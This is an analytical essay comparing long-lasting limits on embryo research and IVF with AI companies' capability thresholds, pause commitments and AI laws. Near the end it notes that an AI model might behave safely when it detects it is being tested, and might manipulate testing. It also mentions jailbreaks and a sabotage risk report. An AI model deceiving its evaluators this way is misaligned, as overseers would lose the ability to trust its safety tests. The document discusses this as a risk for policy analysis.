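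The most informative comparison is between two rules that differ in who can change them. British law and the guidelines of the International Society for Stem Cell Research both set a 14-day limit, which laboratories reached in 2016. The society dropped the limit in 2021, while Parliament has kept it. The Hastings Center explains that the society's 2016 guidelines included the 14-day rule and sorted research into work that needed ordinary review, work that needed specialist review and work that was prohibited. Robin Lovell-Badge, who led the 2021 revision, told Scientific American that scientists were "not simply giving green lights", because longer cultures would face tougher review.

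Critics objected to the order of events more than to the review. The society's guidelines, quoted in Progress Educational Trust's *New embryo and stem cell research guidelines*, called for "public conversations" about longer embryo research, but the society removed its own prohibition before those conversations had taken place. An article published by the Royal Society of Canada argued that there was no legitimate reason to do so. The conversations could just as well have considered a shorter limit, and countries without laws might become havens for the research.

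The HFEA provides a second comparison, between a rule it controlled and one set by Parliament. It reversed its own policy on tissue matching within two years, under pressure from families. It has wanted a 28-day limit on embryo research since 2024, but only Parliament can change the current 14-day limit. If the HFEA had held that power, the 14-day limit would probably be gone already. Parliament may have kept the limit partly for lack of time, though, as it has revised the 1990 Act only once.

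A rule can also be too hard to amend. Law 40 survived its referendum and parliament did not amend it, so its opponents turned to the courts. Benöhr-Laqueur blames the German problem partly on legislators who knew how quickly IVF was advancing but included no clause for revising the Act.

The American riders do not fit this pattern. One has lasted three decades and the other more than ten years, even though both expire every year. Congress renews them automatically unless someone is willing to fight over a few lines in a very large spending bill. When House members considered dropping the 2015 rider, Darnovsky (2019) defended it in *The Wrong Way to Make Policy About Heritable Genome Modification* as the barrier that had reassured Americans after the births in China. Memories of those births made it an especially bad time to argue for removing the rider.

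The last candidate explanation is a permitted zone, meaning lawful work that gives the people under a rule a reason to defend it. British researchers campaigned for the 1990 Act, with its 14-day limit, because the likely alternative was a ban. German doctors had no lawful way to test embryos, so they had little to lose by challenging the law. Since 2011 they have been able to test lawfully in some cases, and the new law is still in force. The Dickey-Wicker amendment restricts only federal funding, which leaves a permitted zone for research paid for in other ways. In 2004 Californians approved $3 billion for stem cell research, so scientists who objected to the federal ban had another source of money.

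### What thirteen lines cannot tell

Several of these rules held because nobody could break them, as with the 14-day limit before 2016. The American position on cloning is an extreme case. The New Atlantis' *Cloning Policy in the United States* recounts that the FDA claimed authority over cloning in a 1998 letter to research review boards, said it would refuse permission on safety grounds, and took no further action. No American is known to have cloned anyone since, but the letter is unlikely to be the reason. The Dickey-Wicker amendment has one of the best records in the table if we count only the years when people had both the means and a reason to break it, but it is also one of the easiest rules to avoid.

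There are also too few cases to tell which causes mattered. Seven causes, each present or absent, can combine in 128 ways, but the table has only thirteen lines. The causes also tend to occur together. Until 2016 the British limit had all seven: a number, a licensing body, little demand for longer cultures, few capable laboratories, a prison term, an outside legislature and a permitted zone. Its success therefore doesn't show which of them were necessary. The cases aren't independent either, since countries copy one another's laws and a single experiment in Shenzhen breached two of the lines.

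Comparisons that hold most things constant are more useful than a count. Parliament and the stem cell society had the same limit and the same science, which suggests that control over amendment explains their different outcomes. Punjab and Kerala had the same law and the same machines but very different sex ratios, which suggests that demand made the difference. Law 40's ban on donors fell while its exclusion of single women survived, though the same parliament passed both and patients travelled to escape both. The court thought that the donor ban contradicted the law's purpose and that the exclusion reflected it. Whether a rule fits its stated purpose and the laws around it may therefore matter as much as any of the seven causes.

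A rule that changes has not necessarily failed. Germany's parliament debated three bills in public before it permitted embryo testing, and Britain spent years reviewing mitochondrial replacement before Parliament voted. Legislators could have refused both changes. Secret violations, or changes made by the people a rule restrains, are better evidence of failure. Norah Fogarty, a scientist at King's College London who wants a longer limit on embryo research, told the Science Media Centre that the choice is "an ethical question for society, not a scientific one". But open debate does not refute the critics' forecast, because legislators whose values have shifted will approve the next step openly.

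### What lasting limits cost

Some critics object to admiring rules for their durability, because a rule can last for decades and do harm throughout. Italian and German couples have the clearest complaint. For about twenty years, German couples at risk of passing on a serious disease could go abroad, accept the risk, or conceive and perhaps end the pregnancy. If this affected several hundred couples a year, the total could be several thousand, although fewer would have known about the test in the early 1990s.

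Benöhr-Laqueur thought the 2010 ruling still left patients worse off than necessary. Doctors had to wait for the later biopsy, which often meant missing the best days for transfer and freezing the embryo until the next cycle. This disadvantage has proved smaller than she feared, because clinics elsewhere have since chosen the later biopsy themselves.

The loss from the 14-day limit is mostly the knowledge that the Nuffield Council on Bioethics hopes researchers would gain from a longer one. Nobody can say how many treatments the limit has delayed, though it cannot have delayed many before 2016. A blocked experiment that might have failed is a weaker argument against a limit than a patient whom a clinic had to turn away.

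*Germ-Line Editing and Congressional Reaction* (2017) argues that Congress cut short a national conversation about a promising science by passing the 2015 rider. The online proposal *Policy recommendations regarding reproductive technology* would remove the rider and let regulators add restrictions if problems appear. That approach suits treatments that doctors can stop, but the first sign of a problem with a heritable change could be a sick child who may pass the change on.

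Macintosh expects infertile Americans to go abroad for mitochondrial replacement because of the rider, and fears that Congress would respond with a criminal ban. She argues that some patients would break the ban, and that the state would then be imprisoning parents and marking their children as people who should not exist. She wants the FDA to receive and judge applications. Her proposal would still let the agency refuse an unsafe trial, which makes it easier to defend than lifting all controls. Congress could adopt it for mitochondrial replacement while keeping the block on edited embryos.

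Legislators could also reduce these drawbacks by setting a date to reconsider each rule. But the Dutch ban on creating embryos for research was meant to be temporary, and parliament still took 24 years to lift it.

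## How capability thresholds and red lines for AI have fared

AI companies have revised their own limits much faster than parliaments revised limits on reproductive technologies. Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and had changed it eight times by July 2026. The policy began as a set of threshold commitments, which are promises of the form "if a model can do X, we will do Y". Eleven other companies have adopted similar policies, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund on the blog of the research organisation GovAI.

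### How a threshold commitment works

The developer names a dangerous ability, tests its models for it, and promises to add safeguards or stop if a model has it. One threshold in the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers known types of chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses this threshold if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use a weapon that might do catastrophic damage.

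Testing is the difficult part, because a model that answers biology questions correctly may still not help a novice succeed in a laboratory. In explaining version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic (2026) wrote that its models now pass most of the quick tests. The company can therefore no longer argue that the risk is low, but the tests do not prove that it is high either. Anthropic also supported a long trial in a real laboratory, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available before such studies finish.

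The safeguards for this threshold are called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). They include classifiers that screen users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous content, with exemptions for some trusted users. Anthropic also pays outsiders to find jailbreaks, ways of tricking a model past its restrictions. It guards the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief who copied them could run the model without any classifiers.

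Anthropic introduced these safeguards in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. It could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, though it had not established that it had. The company says the policy pushed it to develop better classifiers, which is plausible because it had made the release of stronger models conditional on having them. But *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's report of the same name, reports that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had not noticed earlier. A developer can therefore act on a threshold as promised and still fail to run the safeguard properly.

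### What the pause commitment required

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of ability. Williams and Freund quote the company's summary, in which it promised not to train or release models "capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risk acceptable.

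The pause commitment always had an exception, stated in a footnote. In 2023 the exception covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe that Anthropic's own AI could help prevent. A year later, Version 2.0 widened it to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, one of the thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic promised that it would then press the US government to act. Many readers still took the commitment to be unconditional, and Williams and Freund fault the company for not correcting them.

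The table lists the main changes to the policy, from its changelog and from Anthropic's log of updates.

| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | First version |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Allowed six months between tests instead of three; dropped a fixed safety margin; added a threshold for AI research |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Split the AI research threshold in two; dropped a promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
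| 2.2 | May 2025 | Stopped requiring ASL-3 security to withstand sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Dropped the pause commitment; added public risk reports and safety goals |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Clarified the AI research threshold and the company's freedom to pause |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | Let the trust that helps oversee the company request outside reviews |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | Redefined the threshold for novel weapons |
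| 3.4 | July 2026 | Redefined the AI research threshold again |

Several of these changes loosened a rule soon after it became inconvenient. In the policy's first year, Anthropic completed one round of tests three days late, and it then doubled the interval between rounds. It also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard in the month it first applied it. Anthropic said that frequent deadlines had led to rushed tests, and that it worried more about many people misusing a public model than about a few employees stealing it. These reasons are sensible, but Anthropic itself had the power to decide whether they were good enough. Version 3.2 of the policy, by contrast, strengthened outside oversight.

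### The rewrite of February 2026

Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company still promises to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3. It moved more demanding measures, such as security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model, to a list of recommendations for the industry, saying it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

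In place of the pause commitment, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals it describes as public but not binding. It has met some of these goals, including one to build an internal method of finding jailbreaks that did at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company finished this in October 2026, almost three months early. This is progress, although Anthropic chose the goal and judged the result.

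Anthropic still has a duty to delay in two situations, both involving models that could automate or greatly speed up the work of top research teams. If it has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, Anthropic will delay until its own safeguards match theirs. Neither situation covers a close race with even one careless rival, when commercial pressure to skimp on safety would probably be greatest.

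Anthropic gave several reasons for the change. Its thresholds had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated", so its uncertain test results did little to persuade other companies or governments to act. US politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and federal regulation had not arrived. One company might be unable to provide some of the safeguards for later levels. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that protection against the most capable states' top-priority operations was "currently not possible". Anthropic also argued that if one careful developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace, though it said this situation had not yet arisen.

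The incentive that the old policy created explains the rewrite better than the argument about rivals does, because an exception in the old policy already let Anthropic lower its safeguards when a rival went ahead without them. If crossing a threshold triggers a very expensive safeguard or a pause, the company has a reason to conclude that its model has not crossed it. Williams and Freund report this incentive as one of the justifications for the rewrite, and it applies to any developer that tests its own models.

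Williams and Freund were at first mostly negative. They thought dropping the commitment made Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have shown the world that the company considered the danger serious, whereas a report that admits high risk but defends deployment would attract less attention. They also worried that other companies would copy the weaker promise but not the new reports. They argued that if competition is the problem, Anthropic should lobby harder for regulation. They ended up more favourable, because they had never thought a pause likely and preferred an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep.

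In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI as thezvi, expects that if a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, Anthropic or any other leading developer will change the threshold or find a way to ignore it. He accepts that companies must sometimes loosen their rules, since otherwise they would never dare to write strict ones. But he wants a much higher bar for changing a rule when a model is about to cross a threshold, even if keeping the rule has drawbacks, because people in a hurry to release a product will find reasons why the crossing should not count.

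In May 2026, Anthropic narrowed its threshold for novel weapons in one respect and widened it in another, which shows how hard it can be to tell a loosening from a correction. The old threshold covered models that could give a capable team significant help of any kind. The new one covers only models that can substitute for scarce experts, and Mowshowitz worries that this ignores other routes to a weapon. But the new threshold also applies to weapons that could do damage comparable to that of COVID-19, whereas the old one required the potential for damage "far beyond" that.

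### A threshold that Anthropic says it has met

Anthropic's threshold for automated research and development is meant to catch AI that greatly speeds up the development of better AI, which could make every other danger arrive sooner. In early 2026 the test was whether a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. On 10 February Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not, but wrote that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. As a precaution, it published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its policy replaced the threshold with a higher one.

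That timing looks bad, although the precautionary report counts in the company's favour. It was no easier to judge whether a model had crossed the new threshold. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that most of the relevant tests had become too easy for Opus 4.6. Anthropic was relying mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff.

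Since July 2026 there have been two ways to meet the threshold. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The other is an observed or expected doubling of the rate of AI progress that automation may plausibly have caused and that seems likely to lead to even faster progress. In the policy's example, computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient in a year, a ninefold gain. Doubling that rate would fit two years of such progress into one, which is an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) rather than an 18-fold one.

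Anthropic's August 2026 risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), METR saw a private version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. In the policy's example, that would be a gain of about 76 times, compared with 81 for a factor of two, a difference far too small to measure reliably. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

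On 10 November Anthropic announced in a stock market filing that it had met the threshold. As Zinner quotes it, the company based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had seen from current ones. A day earlier, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain about this. The statements are compatible because the policy counts an expected doubling. Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's news or policy pages.

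Outsiders cannot check the forecast. METR had unusually deep access, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic did not want competitors to use the information to speed up their work. That may be a good reason, but it leaves the public relying on the judgement of a company with an interest in the result.

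Now that the threshold has been met, the policy commits Anthropic to ambitious security research, systematic tests of its models' behaviour, risk reports with outside review, and logs of all critical AI development, which AI would search for signs of misconduct by staff or models. It does not require a pause. Mowshowitz's prediction failed in this case, since the company declared the threshold met rather than redefining it again. But the consequences were far milder than they would have been under a strict pause rule, so the episode also supports the argument that companies report crossings more readily when the consequences are mild.

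Anthropic later paused the general release of new advanced models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 30 November that the pause was meant to let safety and security keep up, according to CNN's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Version 3.1 had made clear that the company could pause whenever it chose. The decision counts against the fear that Anthropic would never hold back a product without a binding promise, but the company is also free to end the pause.

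Pausing general release also does little about the danger that the R&D threshold describes, which comes from using models inside the company. According to Mowshowitz, the August risk report already covered one model that Anthropic kept for internal use and that was somewhat more capable than the best public model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei still calls a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He wants legislation to set speed limits that prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. A Russian news report, RBC's *Глава Anthropic Дарио Амодеи назвал пять принципов для «ограничения скорости» самосовершенствования ИИ* (2026), adds that he called for a mandatory pause of 60 to 90 days after a company trains a new frontier model (one of the most advanced). As of 2 December, Anthropic still listed version 3.4 as its current policy.

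### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, barred the company from releasing any model that still posed a high risk after safeguards, and from further developing any that still posed a critical risk. The April 2025 version keeps the same basic structure. It requires sufficient safeguards before release for models with "High" capability, and during development as well for models with "Critical" capability. OpenAI also added a category for AI that improves itself, and stopped tracking persuasion in the framework, leaving it to other company policies.

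The 2025 version also lets OpenAI reduce its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, to announce the adjustment publicly, to check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and to stay more protective than the other developer. This resembles Anthropic's old exception more than its new policy, which starts from a less demanding standard that Anthropic may raise.

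Google DeepMind introduced its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and revised it in February and September 2025. The framework sets "critical capability levels", and the company runs early-warning tests that should show when a model is nearing one. The September revision added a level for harmful manipulation, a subject close to one that OpenAI had removed five months earlier. In the February version, Google DeepMind described some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and wrote that its own adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

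So by April 2025, ten months before Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, all three companies had made at least some of their safeguards depend on what rivals did. Each clause is reasonable for the company that wrote it, because one company's strict rules achieve little if another releases a model with the same abilities and no safeguards. But if every company may lower its standards in response to the others, one careless release could lead all of them to do so.

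These clauses have not stopped companies from adding safeguards when a result was uncertain. In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a version that could carry out tasks on a computer, as having High capability in biology and chemistry, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. The next month, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached an early-warning level for help with biological or chemical weapons. Both companies released their models with extra safeguards, as Anthropic had done with Claude Opus 4. These cases were easier because the safeguards were ready and no company had to give up a product.

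### What the law requires

Governments have made parts of this system compulsory. The table compares the legal limits with the main international appeals.

| Limit | Whom it binds | Who enforces it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, prohibited practices | Companies and public bodies that supply or use the banned systems in the EU | Mainly national authorities; fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover | In force since February 2025 |
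| EU AI Act, largest models | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | European Commission; fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | Duties since August 2025, Commission enforcement since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, with most duties falling on those with revenue above $500 million | State attorney general; up to $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
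| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | State attorney general; up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations | Signed December 2025; takes effect January 2027 |
| Global Call for AI Red Lines | Nobody | Nobody | No international agreement yet |
| Paris Call | Nobody by law; six countries and ten companies signed | No penalties | Signed November 2026 |

The EU's prohibited AI practices are the closest thing to red lines in force. The 2024 AI Act listed eight, including social scoring, building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting images, and inferring employees' emotions at work except for medical or safety reasons. The bans cover uses, and a company can usually tell what its product is for. They don't address unintended things a very capable model might do.

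The Act addresses that problem by placing duties on developers of the largest models. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. People can check this threshold against records, as they can Warnock's fourteen-day limit, but it measures danger only roughly. Developers must test these models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Those with models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

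Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed. Signatories define in advance what level of risk they will accept, and agree to go ahead with a model only if it meets those criteria. This is close to the pause commitment that Anthropic removed from its own policy. The Commission can now investigate whether a developer meets the underlying legal duties. The code's weakness is that each company proposes the criteria for its own models.

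California's law depends even more on what companies write. It applies to developers who have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU figure. The largest of these developers must publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The law does not set a level of danger at which they must stop. A company may weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic handles its legal duties in a separate compliance framework, so California does not automatically enforce every promise in the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. New York's law is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident.

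### The campaign for international red lines

The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched during the UN General Assembly's high-level week in September 2025, urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that no company could rewrite. These red lines were to be clear and verifiable, with strong means of enforcement. The call had more than 200 prominent signatories, including Nobel laureates and AI scientists. Its suggestions included bans on giving AI control of nuclear weapons and on systems that can copy themselves without human permission.

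With less than a month left, governments have not reached such an agreement. Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026) that on 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to develop a global framework within a year. His deadline is almost a year after the campaign's.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, signed on 9 November 2026, is more modest. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) lists France and Canada among the countries that signed, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft among the companies. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines and no common limit on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, so the companies that did have major competitors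 that have not made even these promises.

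## What the reproductive record implies for limits on AI

In January 2026 Baroness Harding of Winscombe, a Conservative peer, asked the British government to consider an inquiry into AI like the Warnock committee's. Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems* (2026) quotes her as telling the House of Lords that Warnock's team had managed "to settle the debate" about embryo research. She praised the government's AI Security Institute for studying what models can do, but wanted ethicists, philosophers and social scientists to work out what models should do. A minister answered a similar request later that month by pointing to the institute's research, according to Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI Debate* (2026).

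The Warnock committee's report did not end the dispute over embryo research. MPs backed a near ban soon after it was published, and supporters of the research needed another five years to persuade them otherwise. An AI inquiry might also produce a workable compromise, but politicians would still have to win support for it.

### Lessons that others have drawn

In *Lessons from history*, Verity Harding (2020) made a more cautious case for learning from Warnock. She was starting a project at Cambridge comparing the committee with the UN Outer Space Treaty, the body that manages internet domain names, and Europe's ban on genetically modified crops. She concluded that government leadership had been critical to building agreement among scientists and the public. In later work she argued that Warnock's clear rules encouraged investment in British life sciences. They may have, but American IVF became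 a big business without a national licensing system, so growth did not depend on clear rules.

Harding also warned against applying old lessons directly to AI. Governments signed the space treaty in 1967, before anyone had walked on the Moon, and did not foresee that spaceflight would become so much cheaper or that private companies would take it up. She therefore expects the treaty to become inadequate, but still thinks a limited early agreement was better than none.

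In *New rules?*, a report for the British research body the Ada Lovelace Institute, Davies and Smakman (2024) looked for lessons in how the UK regulates medicines, financial services and carbon emissions. They concluded that voluntary schemes are "no substitute for robust public oversight" and that regulators and independent bodies should lead the design of safety tests. They also found that asking a regulator to promote growth or innovation can weaken its work on safety.

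The 14-day limit fared differently in British law and in the stem cell society's guidelines, which supports Davies and Smakman's view of voluntary schemes. But they also want to set up AI regulators early and adjust the regulators' functions as evidence arrives, and that flexibility makes a regulator easier to influence. Pressure from a few families helped to change the HFEA's policy on tissue matching, and an AI regulator with similar freedom would face pressure from some of the richest companies in the world.

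The legal scholar Matthijs Maas has collected cases in which governments, companies or inventors delayed or abandoned a technology. States gave up most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they began or considered. The US, Britain and the Soviet Union dropped weapons designed to scatter radioactive dust, even though an attempt to ban them by treaty had failed. Maas argues that people underestimate restraint because they seldom hear about weapons that were never built.

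He does not think this makes it easy to restrain AI. Restraint has worked better when a technology took a long time to develop and its developers had nothing to sell along the way, when one institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. Human cloning meets most of these conditions, but AI companies can sell each model while they build the next.

### The Asilomar precedent

AI researchers have borrowed directly from the pause on recombinant DNA research, which ended with a conference at Asilomar in California in 1975. In 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, met at the same site and produced 23 voluntary principles for AI. In March 2023 it called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Unlike the biologists in 1974, AI developers did not pause.

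*Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) argues that Asilomar was a poor model to copy. About 140 scientists, mostly molecular biologists, spent four days discussing how to contain new organisms. Because the people developing the technology chose the questions, the public had little say over its commercial and social effects. Many of the original organisers attended a follow-up meeting in 2000, which concluded that the approach no longer suited new technologies, partly because commercial interests had become so strong.

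Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, sees Asilomar's legacy as its approach to self-regulation, which outlasted its specific rules. Paul Berg, who led the call for the 1974 pause, saw a difficulty in applying that approach to AI, since most of his colleagues had worked in public institutions, whereas most AI scientists work for private companies (Quartz, *What AI mavens can learn from a 1975 genetics conference*).

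Self-regulation of laboratory safety seems to have worked in the 1970s. Blue and Hogan's objection is harder to answer when the question is what a technology should be for. It also applies strongly to AI companies, which define the dangers, test for them and profit if a model passes.

### Comparing the rules feature by feature

The table compares the 14-day limit with two kinds of limit for AI, one based on the amount of computing used in training and the other on a dangerous ability.

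| Feature | British 14-day limit | Limit on training compute | Limit on dangerous ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Days in culture | Arithmetic operations | Tests and expert judgement |
| Gate | HFEA licence | Large data centres and advanced chips | None before training |
| Who can rewrite it | Parliament | Lawmakers, if it is in a statute | Usually the developer |
| Demand to cross it | Some researchers | Very strong | Very strong |
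| Who could cross it | A few specialised laboratories | A small but growing number of developers | Any developer with a good enough model |

Training compute is about as easy to count as days, because it equals operations per second multiplied by training time. A data centre that performs 4 × 10¹⁹ useful operations a second will reach 10²⁶, the threshold in California's law, after 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. An inspector could compare the developer's figure with the data centre's records.

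An AI model's ability is much harder to measure than an embryo's age. Anthropic writes in its current policy that it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" about which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. *Bright-Line Policy and the Future of the Fourteen-Day Rule* attributes the success of the embryo limit to its clarity, its stability and the public trust it fostered. A threshold that depends on tests nobody has designed yet starts without clarity or stability.

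Regulators could control the making of the largest AI models at something like a single point. Davies and Smakman note that a few US companies control most of the computing and data infrastructure that developers need. A regulator could watch those companies far more easily than India can watch its ultrasound clinics. But this would limit only the making of large models, because people who already have a model's weights can run it, or train it further for a new purpose, with much less computing.

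Anthropic's rules also show how easily a company can rewrite its own policy, whereas the HFEA cannot change the 14-day limit. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the trust that helps oversee the company. Anthropic must publish the new version by the day it takes effect, so outsiders may have no chance to object beforehand.

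Demand is the biggest difference between the two fields. Longer embryo culture has no paying customers, while a better AI model can bring in billions of dollars. Even so, investors may tolerate some delay. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company's shares rose about 7 per cent when the market opened after the announcement. A single morning's trading is weak evidence, and investors might react differently to a year-long delay.

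### What happened when each line came within reach

People gave up little when they first agreed to the 14-day limit and to Anthropic's pause commitment. In 2016, when laboratories could finally grow embryos for almost 14 days, three supporters of the research conceded in a commentary quoted by The Verge Today that the rule had worked "partly because it has been technologically challenging to break it". Anthropic's models were well below the most dangerous levels in 2023, when the company promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind.

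British scientists still have to obey the embryo limit ten years after it became feasible to reach it. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment after 29 months, when its models were approaching the AI research threshold. This contrast supports the idea that a rule lasts longer when the people it restrains cannot change it. The comparison is imperfect, though, because Anthropic had competitors and a lot of money at stake, while Parliament could keep the embryo limit by doing nothing. Anthropic also never said it had reached a point where the old policy required a pause.

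In November 2026 Anthropic adopted its own 14-day limit. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes the company's promise that, for the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research to improve the abilities of future models. Anthropic has also delayed the main training of its next model from November to January, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026).

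Häggström considers 14 days absurdly short. He supposes that AI might need six more generations of models to improve itself to a dangerous level. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days, while six of the 60-to-90-day waits that Amodei wants the law to require would total 360 to 540 days. The actual delay could be shorter, because the company can use each wait for testing it would have done anyway.

Anyone can count these 14 days, but Anthropic decides when training has finished and whether a model advances the frontier. The waiting period also only delays use of the new model, which Anthropic may begin on day 15, whereas the embryo limit requires British researchers to end a culture permanently by day 14.

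### Turning a capability threshold into a 14-day rule

Take Anthropic's threshold for known chemical and biological weapons, and suppose a legislature wanted a rule for the same danger that worked like the 14-day limit. It might have four parts:

1. Nobody may use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model without a licence.
2. To get a licence, a developer must satisfy a regulator about its tests, its safeguards and its protection of the weights.
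3. The developer and the owner of the data centre must keep separate records of the computing used, and inspectors may compare them.
4. Only the legislature may raise the limit.

This rule would improve on a company policy in three ways. The developer would need permission before the model existed, so it could not decide after months of expensive work that the threshold was ambiguous. Two sets of records would make cheating harder. A company that wanted to train a larger model without a licence would have to persuade legislators in public.

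A limit counted in days works for embryos because ordinary embryos develop on roughly the same schedule. A limit on computing works less well for AI models because their abilities also depend on their training data and methods. It could miss a dangerous smaller model trained on specialised biology data, or restrict a harmless huge model trained mainly to produce video. Day limits already have the same problem with embryo models, which are grown from stem cells and may not follow the usual schedule.

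Cheaper computing would then weaken the rule every year. Suppose better algorithms cut the computing needed for the same result by two-thirds each year, as in Anthropic's example, and the price of computing halves every two years. The table shows the effect on a model that initially needs 10²⁶ operations, costing $100 million.

| Years later | Operations for the same ability | Cost of computing |
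|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | $100 million |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | $24 million |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | $5.6 million |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | $1.3 million |

Within a year, a developer could build the same model with far less computing than the limit allows. After three years, thousands of organisations could afford to build it. These rates are illustrative, but any steady gain in efficiency would weaken the limit in the same way. To keep covering models of the same ability, the legislature in this example would have to divide the limit by three every year, far more often than Parliament revises the 1990 Act.

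A model can also pass the danger point before anyone tests it. An embryo on day 10 cannot suddenly reach day 14, but a model may gain an ability partway through training or when someone connects it to better tools. The ninefold annual gain in Anthropic's example is a threefold gain every six months. A developer that tests twice a year would therefore need to treat a model as dangerous once it comes within a factor of three of the threshold. If automation doubled the rate of progress, the six-month gain would be ninefold, and the developer would need a ninefold safety margin.

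Unlike an embryo, which cannot hide its age from an inspector, an AI model might mislead inspectors by behaving safely because it has detected that it is being tested. Anthropic says that AI may become increasingly able to detect and manipulate testing.

The Nuffield Council on Bioethics proposed an outer limit in law for embryo research and shorter ones in individual licences, and a similar structure may be part of the solution for AI. An AI law could let the regulator lower the compute limit or demand extra tests, but allow only the legislature to relax the rule. That would deal with cheaper computing, at least while large developers still needed large data centres. But it would also bring more harmless models into the licensing system every year, and smaller developers would have good reason to complain about the cost.

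This arrangement still could not measure danger directly. The compute threshold would determine only who needs a licence, and inspectors would have to judge the model itself. The independence of the people who design the tests therefore matters at least as much as the threshold.

### How AI differs from embryo research

AI advances faster than reproductive medicine did. Laboratories took 26 years to reach the 14-day limit, whereas Anthropic needed its ASL-3 safeguards 20 months after publishing its first policy. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) argues that AI companies must slow their improvement of models so that work on preventing risks can keep up. If an AI inquiry appointed in 2027 took as long to produce a law as Warnock's did, the law would arrive in 2035. The speed of AI is a reason to set limits early, but it also makes limits more likely to become useless or harmful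 if only a slow legislature can adjust them.

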